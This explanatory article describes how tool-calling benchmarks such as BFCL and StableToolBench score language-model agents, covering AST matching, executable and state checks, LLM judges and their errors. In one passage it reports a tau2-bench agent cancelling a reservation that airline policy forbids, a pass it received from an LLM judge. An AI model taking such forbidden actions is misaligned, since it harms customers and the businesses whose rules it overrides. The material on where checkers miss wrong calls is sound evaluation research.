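# How benchmarks such as StableToolBench and BFCL measure whether language-model agents call external tools correctly

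## What is a tool call, and what can a benchmark check about it?

A tool call (or function call) is a structured request from a language model that names a function and gives values for its parameters, the function's inputs. Language models only produce text, so on their own they cannot look up today's weather, cancel a flight or run a program on another machine. With tool calling, the model writes the request and ordinary software carries it out. Many of the functions are APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or an action from another. A model that makes such calls in a loop, using each response to choose its next step, is an agent.

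A tool-calling benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring what models do on them. Two of the best known are the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from UC Berkeley, and StableToolBench, from a group centred on Tsinghua University. BFCL mostly compares a model's calls, or their effects, with stored correct answers, while StableToolBench has a second language model decide whether the agent solved the task. Following a single call from start to finish helps explain why someone would choose one method over the other.

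### From a question to a call and back

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the page for a version of the benchmark in a UK government library of AI tests, shows one full test item. The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time, imagines rolling it 20 times, and asks "what are the odds that I'll get exactly five sixes?" The model also receives a schema, a machine-readable description of a function that gives its name, its purpose, its parameters and their types, and which parameters the caller must supply. Here the function is `calc_binomial_probability`, which computes the probability of k successes in n trials. It requires the integers n and k, and a decimal number p for the chance of success on one trial. The reference answer, which the benchmark's authors recorded as correct, is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

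The item is easy, but a model can still get it wrong. "Six" is a face of the die here, not the count, and 60% has to become 0.6. The schema wouldn't catch either mistake, because k=6 is a valid integer and p=60 is a valid number. The item does offer only one function, so the model doesn't have to pick the right one from a long list. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, because accuracy is higher when the list is short.

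The same guide breaks the exchange into five steps. For the die, they go like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's question and the schema.
2. The model replies with the call.
3. The application runs the function, which returns about 0.0013.
4. The application sends that number back, together with the question, the schema and the model's own call.
5. The model writes a reply to the user ("about 0.13%"), or asks for another call.

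The developer's application usually runs the function that the model calls, though the model provider's servers run a few tools, such as web search. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only the function's schema and its result, never its code. A single response can contain several calls, so each call has an identifier that links it to its output. A response can also contain no calls, which is correct when the model can answer from information it already has.

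Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops calling tools. The die example needs one pass, but moving a passenger to another flight might take a search, a check of the fare rules and then the booking, with each call depending on values from the one before. Errors can build up across these calls, and how much they matter depends partly on how the developer runs the agent. Under chain of thought (CoT), the agent follows a single sequence of steps to the end, while under depth-first search (DFS), it can abandon a line of steps, return to an earlier point and try another branch.

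*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ToolBench benchmark, used a version of depth-first search (DFS) because one bad call could trap a straight run, without backtracking, in repeating the same faulty request. With ChatGPT as the model, the share of tasks judged passed rose from 35.3% for straight runs to 63.8% with the search. Because searching costs more, the straight run was also repeated until it had cost as much, and its pass rate reached 44.5%. Extra attempts therefore explain about a third of the gain. A tool-calling score depends on both the model and the program that drives it, so two scores for the same model are comparable only if that program was the same.

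### Five things a benchmark can check

The exchange produces several kinds of evidence, but a benchmark's evaluator, the program or model that determines the official result, rarely uses all of them.

| What the evaluator checks | In the die example | Evaluator that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the call | The function's name and n=20, k=5, p=0.6 match the reference | Fixed rules |
| The result of running it | The call returns about 0.0013, as the reference call does | Fixed rules |
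| The state it leaves | Nothing to check, since a calculation changes no data | Fixed rules |
| The final answer to the user | The reply gives odds of about 0.13% | Fixed rules for one number; an LLM judge for free prose |
| The decision not to call | No call if the user asks about the weather instead | Fixed rules |

Checking the text of a call takes the least work, because nobody has to run anything. BFCL does this by AST matching, in which a program parses the call into its parts (an abstract syntax tree) and compares each part with the reference answer. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the idea earlier to score calls that load machine-learning models from public collections. Code is usually tested by running it on known inputs, but that could not show whether a call had loaded a model equivalent to the reference, since more than 40 models could classify an image, for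 example. Matching the parsed call against the paper's database showed which entry, if any, the language model had picked, and distinguished calls to the wrong API from calls to one that did not exist.

A text check can reject a correct call because it recognises only the answers somebody wrote down. For example, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` computes the chance that exactly 15 of the 20 rolls are not sixes, which is the same as the chance of exactly five sixes. A strict comparison with the reference rejects this call. An executable check runs both calls and compares their results, so it accepts the call if it allows for rounding differences in the last decimal place. But an executable check needs a function that works and gives the same output every time, and many real services do neither.

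When a tool call changes data, its return value may not show whether the change was correct. A booking function, for example, might return only a confirmation, so a benchmark also needs to check what the database now contains. A state check compares the simulated system after the agent has finished with the state that the reference calls would have produced. Any sequence of calls that ends in the right state passes. The check ignores anything that doesn't change the database, including what the agent told the user.

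Two checks of the same run can reach opposite verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of businesses such as an airline and a shop. A customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the airline's policy forbids it. The state check fails the run because the reservation should still be there. An LLM judge, a language model that acts as the evaluator, passes the run. The judge worked from the transcript, in which the conversation ended smoothly and politely.

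That case is also a failure to hold back, the last row of the table. Fixed rules handle this well because they only have to check whether the agent acted and whether it should have. Im combines these two checks into four outcomes: a correct action, a missed action, a correct refusal and a "premature commitment" like the cancelled reservation. The scheme needs no model and gives the same result every time, but it is crude. An agent that cancels the wrong booking when a cancellation was due still counts as having acted correctly. BFCL's relevance detection checks something simpler, whether any of the available functions fits the request. In the airline case, the function fitted the request but the policy ruled it out.

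### Fixed rules, LLM judges and wrong verdicts

Fixed rules are least reliable for checking the final answer. A rule that looks for "0.13%" in a reply will miss "roughly one in 770" unless someone anticipated that wording. With open-ended tasks, the whole run becomes hard to check with fixed rules. Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to record one correct solution path per task, because the APIs behind ToolBench changed over time and the number of possible paths was unlimited. They instead had ChatGPT judge the runs, which produced a pass rate (the share of tasks judged passed) and a win rate (the share of paired comparisons won against a baseline).

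An LLM judge can accept an unexpected but sound solution, but it is less consistent than fixed rules and sometimes gets the facts wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) examined four families of tool-calling benchmarks and found typical failures with both methods. Fixed rules rejected good runs over punctuation or over data differences irrelevant to the task. LLM judges credited agents with work they had not done, and their scores changed from one run to the next.

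Comparing an evaluator's verdicts with those of human experts who reviewed the full record of each run reveals two kinds of error. A false negative is a run that the experts judged correct but the evaluator failed, and a false positive is a run that the experts judged incorrect but the evaluator passed. False negatives lower the score and false positives raise it, so a score can be accurate by accident. If an evaluator wrongly fails ten runs out of 100 and wrongly passes ten others, the total is exactly right even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

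The audit's example of a false negative is another tau2-bench task, which it lists under retail although the task concerns flights. The user wants two reservations cancelled and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. All five expected calls match, and so does the database. The run fails because the reply does not contain the string "1628", a total that includes the flights the user asked to cancel. The check worked as written, but the reference answer was wrong. An LLM judge given the same reference might well have failed the run too.

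The false positive is more debatable. A user asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without ever calling the return tool. The run passes because the database is unchanged, which matches the expected end state. Vaghasiya and colleagues treat this as a gap in the scoring, which never explicitly required the return. But if the task's author deliberately chose an unchanged database as the expected end state, the handover may have been the intended outcome. The expert label is the best available standard for h, but it is still a person's judgment of what the agent should have done for the user.

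### From APIBench to the audits

The first of these benchmarks was APIBench, which Patil and colleagues released with Gorilla in May 2023. It checked single calls without running them. ToolBench followed in July, with tasks that could take many steps and relied on more than 16,000 real, live APIs. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce some of ToolBench's results months later, every method they tested scored lower than the original paper had reported, and many of the APIs no longer worked. Their benchmark, *StableToolBench*, released in March 2024, first looks for a stored response to a call, then tries the real API, and as a last resort has a language model generate a plausible response. It also replaced ToolBench's judge with GPT-4.

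BFCL had gone live a few weeks earlier, and it has changed a good deal since. The project's list of updates, which survives in a copy of its code, G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, gives the dates:

- February 2024: the first version, with single-turn calls and AST matching.
- August 2024: V2, which added "live" items. These are items that companies and other users contributed; the word does not mean that the calls go to live services.
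- September 2024: V3, with conversations of several turns and state checks.
- July 2025: V4, which covers web search, memory and how sensitive models are to the format of the prompt.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as BFCL V4, reported that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. The benchmark is still maintained, and Gorilla's official BFCL package had a new release in March 2026.

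StableToolBench also changed in 2025. Its simulated APIs had run on a commercial model whose owner could update it at any time. Guo and colleagues had already identified this as a weakness, and they thought the lasting solution would be an open model trained for the job. MirrorAPI, a model trained to imitate API responses, came out that year. By 2026 some researchers had moved from studying agents to studying evaluators. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, which covers four benchmark families including BFCL V4, appeared in July, and Im published the comparison of evaluators on tau2-bench in November.

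## How does AST matching decide that a call is right?

APIBench used an early form of AST matching that searched the parsed code for a subtree matching an entry in its database. For a call such as `torch.hub.load`, which loads a machine-learning model, the evaluator compared the arguments that identify the model and ignored optional ones such as `pretrained=True`.

BFCL still parses each call but compares more of it. Much of the benchmark tests whether the model fills in argument values correctly, so an evaluator that ignored optional arguments would miss some mistakes.

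The exact rules are in the checker's code, which the code change *feat* copied from BFCL V3 into Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building AI applications. BFCL's code may have changed in small ways since then, but later descriptions agree on the main points. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) lists strict checks on names and types, and an all-or-nothing rule for several calls. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, write that the method, unlike plain string matching, tolerates reordered arguments and differences in formatting, but it is strict about types.

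### The rules in order

When an item expects a single Python call, the checker works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

1. Parse the output. If Python's own parser can't read the text as a function call, the item fails.
2. Count the calls. There must be exactly one.
3. Compare the function's name with the name in the schema. They must be identical.
4. Look for every parameter that the schema marks as required.
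5. Go through the parameters that the model supplied. Each must appear in both the schema and the reference answer.
6. Check the type of each value. A whole number may stand in for a decimal number, but not the other way round.
7. Look for the value in a list of acceptable values.
8. Look for parameters that the model left out. Each must be one that the reference answer allows it to leave out.

Steps 5 to 7 run on one parameter at a time, in the order the model wrote the parameters. That order doesn't affect whether the call passes.

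The list in step 7 gives the method most of its flexibility. A BFCL reference answer contains a list of accepted values for each parameter, and a value passes if it appears anywhere in its list. For example, the list for a city might contain both "New York" and "New York, NY". NVIDIA's documentation page *BFCL Evaluation Type* shows that these lists are stored separately from the questions, in a folder named `possible_answer`. Somebody has to think of the accepted values in advance, and the quality of the verdicts depends heavily on how well they do it.

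The same lists cover optional parameters. Suppose the function in the die example also took an optional parameter `digits`, the number of decimal places in the result, with a default of 4. If the list for `digits` contained 4 and an empty string, the model could write `digits=4` or leave the parameter out. If the user had asked for two decimal places, the list would contain only 2, and a call without the parameter would fail at step 8. If the reference answer didn't mention `digits` at all, a call that used it would fail at step 5, even though the schema allows the parameter and the value might be harmless.

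The checker compares text more loosely. It first removes spaces and seven punctuation marks (, . / - _ * ^) from both the model's value and the acceptable ones, puts everything in lower case and turns single quotes into double quotes. According to a comment in the code, this is so that models don't lose marks for writing "April 1,2024" or "April 1 2024" instead of "April 1, 2024", all of which become `april12024`.

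This rule handles differences in punctuation well, but it can also remove differences that matter. In American date order, 1/12/2024 is 12 January and 11/2/2024 is 2 November, but both become `1122024`. If the schema treats the date as text, a model that books the wrong date passes. Because the checker compares such dates only as text, "2024-04-01" doesn't match "April 1, 2024", though they are the same day, and it fails unless it is also in the list of accepted answers.

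Lists of values go through the same clean-up, and their order matters. If the reference is `["ham", "olives"]`, a model that orders a pizza with `["olives", "ham"]` fails unless the test's author also recorded that order. The checker also makes the opposite error, accepting a list where the schema asks for a tuple, another Python type for a sequence of values. The programmers acknowledge this in a code comment and say they hope to find a better solution later.

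### The die example under these rules

BFCL scores the die item by running the call, but the item's schema, which Inspect Evals prints in full, can also illustrate AST matching. The verdicts below follow from the code in Llama Stack and assume that the reference answer allows only 20 for n, 5 for k and 0.6 for p.

| What the model writes | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | Pass | Every value is in its list |
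| `p=0.6, n=20, k=5` | Pass | The checker goes by parameter names |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60` | Fail | 60 becomes 60.0, which has the right type but isn't in the list |
| `n=20, k=5, p="60%"` | Fail | p must be a number, and this is text |
| `n=20.0, k=5, p=0.6` | Fail | n must be an integer, and 20.0 is a decimal number |
| `n=20, k=5` | Fail | The required parameter p is missing |
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6, sides=6` | Fail | The schema has no parameter called `sides` |
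| `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` | Fail | 15 isn't in the list for k |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60/100` | Pass | The parser works out the division before the comparison |
| `20, 5, 0.6` | Fail | The parser discards values without names, so n appears to be missing |

Most of these verdicts are fair. A probability can't be 60, and a function with three parameters would normally raise an error if given a fourth. The case of `n=20.0` is less clear. Recent versions of JSON Schema, the standard behind most tool schemas, count 20.0 as an integer, but Python's built-in routine for counting combinations rejects it. Whether the call would work depends on the function's code, which the checker doesn't have.

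The call with k=15 and p=0.4 is a false negative, since it gives the same probability as the reference call. Adding 15 to the list for k and 0.4 to the list for p would let this call pass, but it would also let `k=15, p=0.6` pass, which gives the chance of fifteen sixes. The checker looks up each parameter separately, so the lists can't record that 15 is right only when p is 0.4.

The last two rows concern the way a model writes its call. `p=60/100` passes because the Python parser does simple arithmetic, but `p=0.2*3` fails because floating-point rounding turns the product into 0.6000000000000001. `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)` is a valid Python call for a function that takes n, k and p in that order. It fails only because this parser discards arguments that aren't named.

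### Several calls at once, and other languages

Some BFCL items are harder than the die question. In a "multiple" item, the model receives several functions and has to choose one. In a "parallel" item, it has to make several calls in a single response. Some items combine the two.

For a parallel item, the reference answer contains several calls. Suppose the user asks for the odds of exactly five sixes and also of exactly six. The checker first counts the model's calls and fails the answer if there aren't exactly two. It then compares the first reference call with each of the model's calls, using the rules above, until one passes. It sets the matching call aside and repeats the process for the second reference call. The model can therefore make the two calls in either order.

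An item fails if any reference call has no match in the model's output. A model that gets each call right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 73% of items with three calls. Items are harder still when the model must also choose among functions. When Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it passed 68% of the parallel items in BFCL's original collection and 55% of those that also offered a choice of functions.

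The checker never revises a match, a small flaw that can make it reject correct calls. For example, suppose the first reference call accepts a k of either 5 or 15 and the second accepts only 5. If the model writes k=5 and then k=15, the checker matches k=5 to the first reference call, which leaves k=15 for the second, and the item fails. The same two calls in the opposite order pass. This can happen only when two reference calls accept some of the same values, which is presumably rare.

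Java and JavaScript items use a different parser, and all their values reach the checker as text. A converter turns each value into the type named in the schema, such as Java's `ArrayList`, before the checker looks it up in the list. Because the converter has already dealt with types, step 6 does little for these two languages.

These calls don't look much like ordinary Java, because the parser expects each argument to have a name, as in `k=5`, and Java has no named arguments. In real Java, `k=5` puts 5 into a variable called k. The IBM paper *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), which reports results on BFCL, questions how these categories test language-specific syntax, such as the way a program creates objects and calls them. The concern seems justified, because a high score in these categories is better evidence that a model can supply values for Java types than that it can write a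 Java call.

### How the call reaches the checker

Models have two ways to produce the calls that all of these rules check. The *bfcl guide*, an independent walkthrough of the benchmark's code, calls these methods function-calling mode and prompting mode.

In native function-calling mode, the test program passes the schemas to the model provider's tool interface, which returns the function's name and arguments in separate fields, usually as JSON, a common text format for structured data. In prompt mode, the schemas are part of the prompt, and the benchmark has to extract the call from the text the model writes. Gorilla's official package adds "-FC" to a model's name when it runs in native mode, because the same model can perform differently in the two modes.

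A correct call is more likely to fail parsing in prompt mode. Llama Stack's version of the parser removes line breaks, adds square brackets around the text if they are missing, and passes the result to Python. It doesn't search for a call inside a longer reply, so if the model writes "The answer is:" before a correct call, or puts a full stop after it, Python reports a syntax error and the item fails at step 1. *Notation Matters* (2026), which used BFCL to compare compact formats for schemas and calls, also treated the model's entire response as the call.

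Strict parsing makes practical sense because an application can't run a call it can't read, however sensible the call is. But a single pass or fail doesn't show whether a model failed to work out the right call or failed to follow a formatting instruction. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports these separately, measuring whether the output is valid JSON, whether the functions and parameter names are right, and whether everything matches exactly. If the JSON is broken, CallNavi uses a further prompt to request a repair before scoring. This helps show what a model understood, but the repaired score overstates how well an application without that step would perform.

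Native mode avoids most of these problems, but it can cause function names to mismatch. Some BFCL functions have a dot in their name, and the interfaces for OpenAI, Mistral and Google models don't accept dots. For those models, the official code replaces the dot with an underscore before it compares names. Without this conversion, a correct call would fail at step 3. Llama Stack dropped the conversion from its copy of the code, which needs it less because it reads calls from plain text.

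The copy has a more serious problem with Java and JavaScript, because it loads their type converters from a module that the code change doesn't include. If the module is missing, a general error handler catches the error and records it as "Invalid syntax". A correct Java call with parameters would then fail, and the failure would look like the model's mistake. Anyone comparing BFCL scores from two programs should check that both pass a call known to be correct.

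The effect of the mode is harder to establish. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, describe native tool calling as "decisive for success" on BFCL, but their results don't entirely fit that description. They list EngGPT2 as having tool calling and Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct as lacking it, yet Moonlight scored higher on BFCL. The models also differ in training and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tool calling. A better test would run the same model in both modes on the same items.

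### What the method makes possible

Because AST matching doesn't require running the calls, it "can easily scale to thousands of functions", as Patil and colleagues write. A new test item needs a question, a schema and lists of acceptable values, but no account with the API provider. In principle, the function doesn't even have to exist.

AST matching also takes little compute, since the evaluator is a short program. *Notation Matters* ran four benchmarks and considered BFCL the most reproducible, because its fixed matcher avoids both the cost of an LLM judge and its variation from run to run. The paper left out BFCL's live items on the grounds that they rely on real APIs whose responses change. This appears to be a misunderstanding of the name "live", since Llama Stack's copy of BFCL matches those items the same way as the others, without calling any service.

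The same response, checker and lists always give the same verdict. The official package stores the models' responses in one step and scores them in another, so a researcher can apply a corrected checker to old responses without running the models again. Running a model again can change the score, because the model may respond differently.

The checker also labels each failure, for example as a missing required parameter or a value of the wrong type. These labels help with debugging, but counts of them can be misleading because the checker stops at the first problem. A call with a wrong name and three wrong values is recorded only as a wrong name.

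### Where matching falls short

AST matching never runs the function, so a call can pass even if the service is unavailable, the user doesn't have permission to use it or a booking number no longer exists. It also doesn't check what the model does with the result. In the die example, a model could pass with a correct call and then, given a result of 0.0013, tell the user that the odds are 13% instead of 0.13%.

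The checker compares the call with the test author's interpretation of the user's request, not with the request itself. If the request is ambiguous, a model fails when it chooses a reasonable reading that the author didn't record. It also fails when it correctly understands a request that the author misread.

Free text causes the most predictable false negatives. Suppose a user asks for a reminder to call the dentist, and the reference answer has `text="Call the dentist"`. A model that writes "call the dentist." passes, because the clean-up step ignores capital letters and full stops. "Call dentist" and "Phone the dentist" both fail. The list of accepted answers could include these two, but dozens of other wordings would also be acceptable, and listing every acceptable email body is unrealistic. Numbers and fixed options (such as "celsius" or "fahrenheit") don't have this problem. Two benchmarks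 with identical rules can therefore have very different numbers of false negatives, depending on how many of their parameters accept free text.

One solution is to compare meanings, but only where the wording can vary. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for function calls in conversations, parses calls much as BFCL does and requires exact matches for numbers and other non-text values. For text, it uses AlignScore, a smaller model trained to judge whether two pieces of text agree. "Phone the dentist" could then get most of the credit. An unchanged copy of AlignScore should give the same pair of texts the same score each time, so this approach loses little repeatability. But it may be too generous with short values such as "Terminal 1" and "Terminal 2", which look very similar but name different places.

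Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a general language model to check meaning while building *HammerBench*, their benchmark for phone assistants. For each instruction, a language model produced a function call twice, once with a worked example in the prompt and once without. The researchers compared the two calls by their overlap in wording and by asking a language model whether they meant the same thing. They treated instructions that produced inconsistent calls as suspect, and people inspected the data afterwards. Checking at this stage means the judge's mistakes can be corrected before anyone relies on them, and its variability no longer affects the scores once the data are fixed.

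HammerBench avoids the free-text problem more drastically. Its main accuracy score checks only the names of functions and parameters, so `p=60` would score the same as `p=0.6`. The benchmark reports wrong values separately, and they are too common to ignore. At the last turn of one set of conversations, GPT-4o's error rates were 8.4% for values, 6.6% for invented parameter names and 8.8% for missing parameters.

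An LLM judge can also score the calls directly. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes a prompt that tells a language model to act as a syntax-tree evaluator and apply BFCL's rules. The judge looks for the call in a record of the agent's run and returns a score of 0 or 1 with an explanation. A stray sentence before the call should therefore be less likely to cause a failure, but some rules become less definite. BFCL's code lets a model omit a parameter if its list of accepted values contains an empty string, whereas under the *UniACE* prompt a missing parameter is a failure unless the judge decides that it is "clearly an optional parameter implied by context".

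A model judge's decision can differ between two runs, and it can change when the provider updates the model. For most parameters a judge adds little, because a program can already compare values such as integers. A design that would use the judge less is to apply the fixed rules first and send it only the calls that fail solely because of a free-text value. Every other verdict would remain repeatable, and the benchmark could report how many passes depended on the judge.

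## What does running the calls add to checking their text?

An executable check runs the model's call and compares its result with that of the reference call, so it can accept correct calls that AST matching rejects. BFCL used executable checks for single calls in its first version. For multi-turn tasks, it also runs the model's calls, but on simulated services, and compares the data in those services afterwards as well as the results.

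### Running a single call

The die question from Inspect Evals is one of BFCL's executable items. Its reference answer is a call, not a number, so the evaluator has to run `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` to find out what result to expect. The function multiplies the number of ways to place five sixes among 20 rolls by the probability of each arrangement:

15,504 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4¹⁵ ≈ 0.00129

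AST matching rejects the call with k=15 and p=0.4, which computes the probability that 15 of the 20 rolls show other faces. There are also 15,504 ways to place those 15 rolls, each with probability 0.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵, so the call returns 0.00129 as well, and an executable check accepts it.

Rounding could still make an equivalent call fail. Computers round after each multiplication, and the item's comparison mode is `exact_match`, so a difference in the last digit is enough to fail a call. The two calls return exactly the same result if the function multiplies the two powers together first, but they may not if it multiplies from left to right.

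Some other ways of writing the die call also get different treatment when a program runs them:

| What the model writes | AST matching | Executable check with exact match |
|---|---|---|
| `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` | Fail | Pass, if rounding doesn't interfere |
| `20, 5, 0.6` | Fail | Pass, if the program runs the text as the model wrote it |
| `n=20.0, k=5, p=0.6` | Fail | Pass only if the function accepts 20.0 for n |
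| `n=20, k=5, p=0.2*3` | Fail | Fail, because the rounding error in p changes the last digits of the result |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60` | Fail | Fail, because the formula gives about −4.4 × 10³⁹ |

Exact match suits calculations, but it would reject correct calls to a service whose data change from minute to minute. BFCL had two looser comparisons for such services. The real-time match accepted a number within 20% of the reference result, which left room for a share price to move between the two calls. The structural match checked that the result had the expected type, that a list had the expected length, and that a record had the expected field names, but it ignored most of the values.

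### Wrong calls that pass and correct calls that fail

A wrong call can return the right result. Suppose a user asks for the chance of exactly five heads in 20 flips of a fair coin, and the model misreads this as 15 heads. It still gets the right number because the two outcomes are equally likely. With a biased coin, the same mistake would give a wrong answer. Searches are a more common source of these false positives, because many different searches find nothing. If the reference search returns an empty list, a search for a misspelled name may also return one and pass.

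The looser comparisons let more mistakes through. A weather report for Paris, Texas has the same fields as one for Paris, France, so a structural match accepts either one. If a euro is worth $1.15 and a pound $1.30, a model that looks up the pound instead of the euro gets a rate only 13% too high, and a real-time match accepts it. AST matching would catch both mistakes because the wrong city or currency appears in the call.

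Correct calls can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. NVIDIA's instructions for running BFCL list the outside services behind the executable items, which supplied share prices, Amazon products, Covid statistics, time zones, slang definitions, exchange rates, film data and map coordinates. A tester needed four API keys to use them. If a service is down, or the tester has reached its request limit, a correct call returns nothing useful. If the data change between the reference call and the model's call, the results may not match.

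These problems occurred in practice. *Granite-Function Calling Model* reported "significant brittleness" in BFCL's REST items, which call web services, and attributed it to limits on calls and unavailable services. Such failures can distort rankings as well as lower scores, because a model tested while services are failing loses points that models tested at other times kept. An outage could also produce false positives. If the service returns the same error message to both calls, the results match, so the evaluator needs to treat errors separately.

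The Granite paper also lists AST and executable scores for the 15 leading models of June 2024. Ten scored lower on the executable items than on the AST items, and five scored higher. Snowflake's Arctic model had the largest gap, with 61% on AST items and 80% on executable ones. The two groups of items contain different questions, so these gaps aren't evidence that the two evaluators disagree. A fair comparison would apply both checks to the same responses.

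BFCL no longer includes the executable categories. EvalScope, an open-source toolkit for testing models, lists 22 categories in *BFCL-v4*, its guide to the current version, and none is an executable single-call category. They were probably removed before V4 came out, because EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* already leaves them out, although NVIDIA's instructions for V3 include them. They were most likely removed because they depended on outside services, since everything that remained in V3 could run without such services.

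The Inspect Evals library still uses these items. It supports only `exec_simple`, the category that contains the die question, so a "BFCL" result from it may come entirely from a category that V4 doesn't have.

### Simulated services

Running single calls on real services is also unsuitable for tests that would book real flights or sell real shares. BFCL V3 therefore added simulated services that run inside the test program. These are ordinary programs with fixed rules, unlike StableToolBench's simulators, which use language models.

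In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the code and data of the multi-turn tasks in the March 2026 release and found eight services with 128 functions in total. The file system, trading account, travel booking service and vehicle controls each appear in 50 of the 200 basic conversations. The other four services are a messaging service, a social network, a ticket system and a calculator. Many conversations use more than one service. For example, a user might book a trip and then post about it.

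Each BFCL conversation has several turns, with the user's messages written in advance. The basic set has 734 turns and 1,142 reference calls, an average of about 1.6 per turn. Every model starts a given conversation with the same files, balances and bookings.

The simulated services appear to solve the problem of changing data. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports running 12 BFCL cases twice each with the network switched off. All 196 function results matched between the two runs, as did the recorded states and the verdicts. The sample is small, but it covered seven of the services.

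A model's score can still change from run to run, because the model may make different calls. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran each open model twice under conditions that made no measurable difference, between 22 and 147 of its 800 verdicts changed. If two models are run only once each, a gap of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### How BFCL checks a turn

According to Kovalenko and Redchych's reading of the code, the checker handles each turn like this:

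1. Extract the model's calls from its output, and drop any step that doesn't decode as a call.
2. Run the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another.
3. Compare the public data in the two copies, such as files, balances and bookings. They must be the same.
4. Look for the result of every reference call among the results that the model's calls have returned so far, in any order.

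A turn also fails if the reference includes a call and the model makes none. EvalScope gives a limit of 20 steps per turn, after which the run stops and counts as a failure. A conversation passes only if all its turns pass, so a model that makes a mistake in one turn and corrects it in the next still fails.

The first step, decoding calls from the model's output, can decide the model's whole score. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, scored 0% in every multi-turn category because BFCL's decoder found no calls in its output. Such a result is weak evidence of whether the model understood the tasks.

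Step 4 is there because reading data doesn't change it. If the user asks for a share price, the trading account looks the same whether the model looked up the right share, the wrong one or none at all. In 299 of the 734 basic turns, about 41%, the reference calls only read or calculate something. Of the rest, 432 change some data and three need no call.

EvalScope describes step 4 as a check on the path of calls, but Kovalenko and Redchych found that the code compares results. Their account is more reliable here because they worked from the code and then rebuilt the part that runs the calls. The code also contains a check on the order of calls, but BFCL has switched it off. Like the executable check, comparing results can miss a wrong call that returns the right result.

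Like AST matching, neither comparison covers the reply to the user. In the 299 turns that only read or calculate, that reply is usually what the user wanted.

The rule that fails a model for making no call can also penalise sensible behaviour. Suppose the model listed the user's bookings in one turn, and the user asks about one of them in the next. The model may be able to answer from that list. But if the reference answer looks the booking up again, the model fails for not making a call, even though step 4 accepts results from earlier turns.

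### Two routes to the same state

Suppose a folder contains only `draft.txt`, and the user asks the model to rename it `final.txt`. The reference answer is one call to `mv`, which moves or renames a file. The model could instead copy the file with `cp` and delete the original with `rm`.

| What the model does | Final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt` with `mv` | Only `final.txt` | Pass |
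| Copies `draft.txt` to `backup.txt`, renames `draft.txt` with `mv`, then deletes `backup.txt` | Only `final.txt` | Pass |
| Copies `draft.txt` to `final.txt`, then deletes `draft.txt` | Only `final.txt` | Pass on state, but it may fail on results |

All three routes leave the same file in the same folder, so they all pass step 3. The two unnecessary calls in the second route don't count against the model.

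The third route is less certain to pass because it never calls `mv`. If `mv` returns a confirmation such as "draft.txt moved to final.txt", neither `cp` nor `rm` will return the same text. The turn would then fail at step 4 even though the user got what they asked for. EvalScope describes this comparison as one for tasks that read data, but Kovalenko and Redchych describe it as covering every reference call, which would make BFCL stricter than a pure state check.

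### Differences that matter and differences that don't

A state check can fail a model over a detail that the user wouldn't care about. Suppose a user asks the model to open a support ticket about a heater. The reference call stores the description "Heater is broken", and the model stores "Heater is broken." with a full stop. The descriptions mean the same thing, but the turn fails because the stored text is different. AST matching would have removed the full stop before comparing the descriptions.

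Vaghasiya and colleagues audited BFCL V4 and found that state mismatches made up 20 of the 25 failures in one set of multi-turn tasks. Some were real mistakes, such as omitting a required action. Others came from punctuation, from differences irrelevant to the task, or from comparing a whole record when only a few of its fields mattered.

BFCL reduces the problem by having the user state every value in the request, so a model rarely has to invent a description. A better checker could compare only the fields that matter for each task. Listing those fields would take more work than comparing everything, and if an author forgot one, the checker would accept calls with a wrong value in it.

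BFCL's checker also misses some differences that do matter. It skips private data, which includes the file system's current folder. If a user asks the model to go to the `reports` folder and it goes to `receipts` instead, the turn can pass. The checker detects the mistake only if it affects a later call, for example by putting a new file in the wrong folder.

### Missing functions, missing values and long contexts

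Three other multi-turn categories use the same 200 conversations, with a complication added to each:

- **Missing function.** BFCL withholds a function that the request needs and supplies it in a later turn. Until then, the model should explain that it can't do the task.
- **Missing parameter.** The user leaves out a value, such as the destination of a flight, and gives it in the next turn. The model should ask for the value and not guess.
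- **Long context.** The services contain a lot of irrelevant data, such as hundreds of extra files, and the model has to find what it needs among them.

Kovalenko and Redchych ran all four categories on 11 open models and two commercial ones. These are the percentages of conversations that passed for four of them:

| Model | Basic | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
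| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 |
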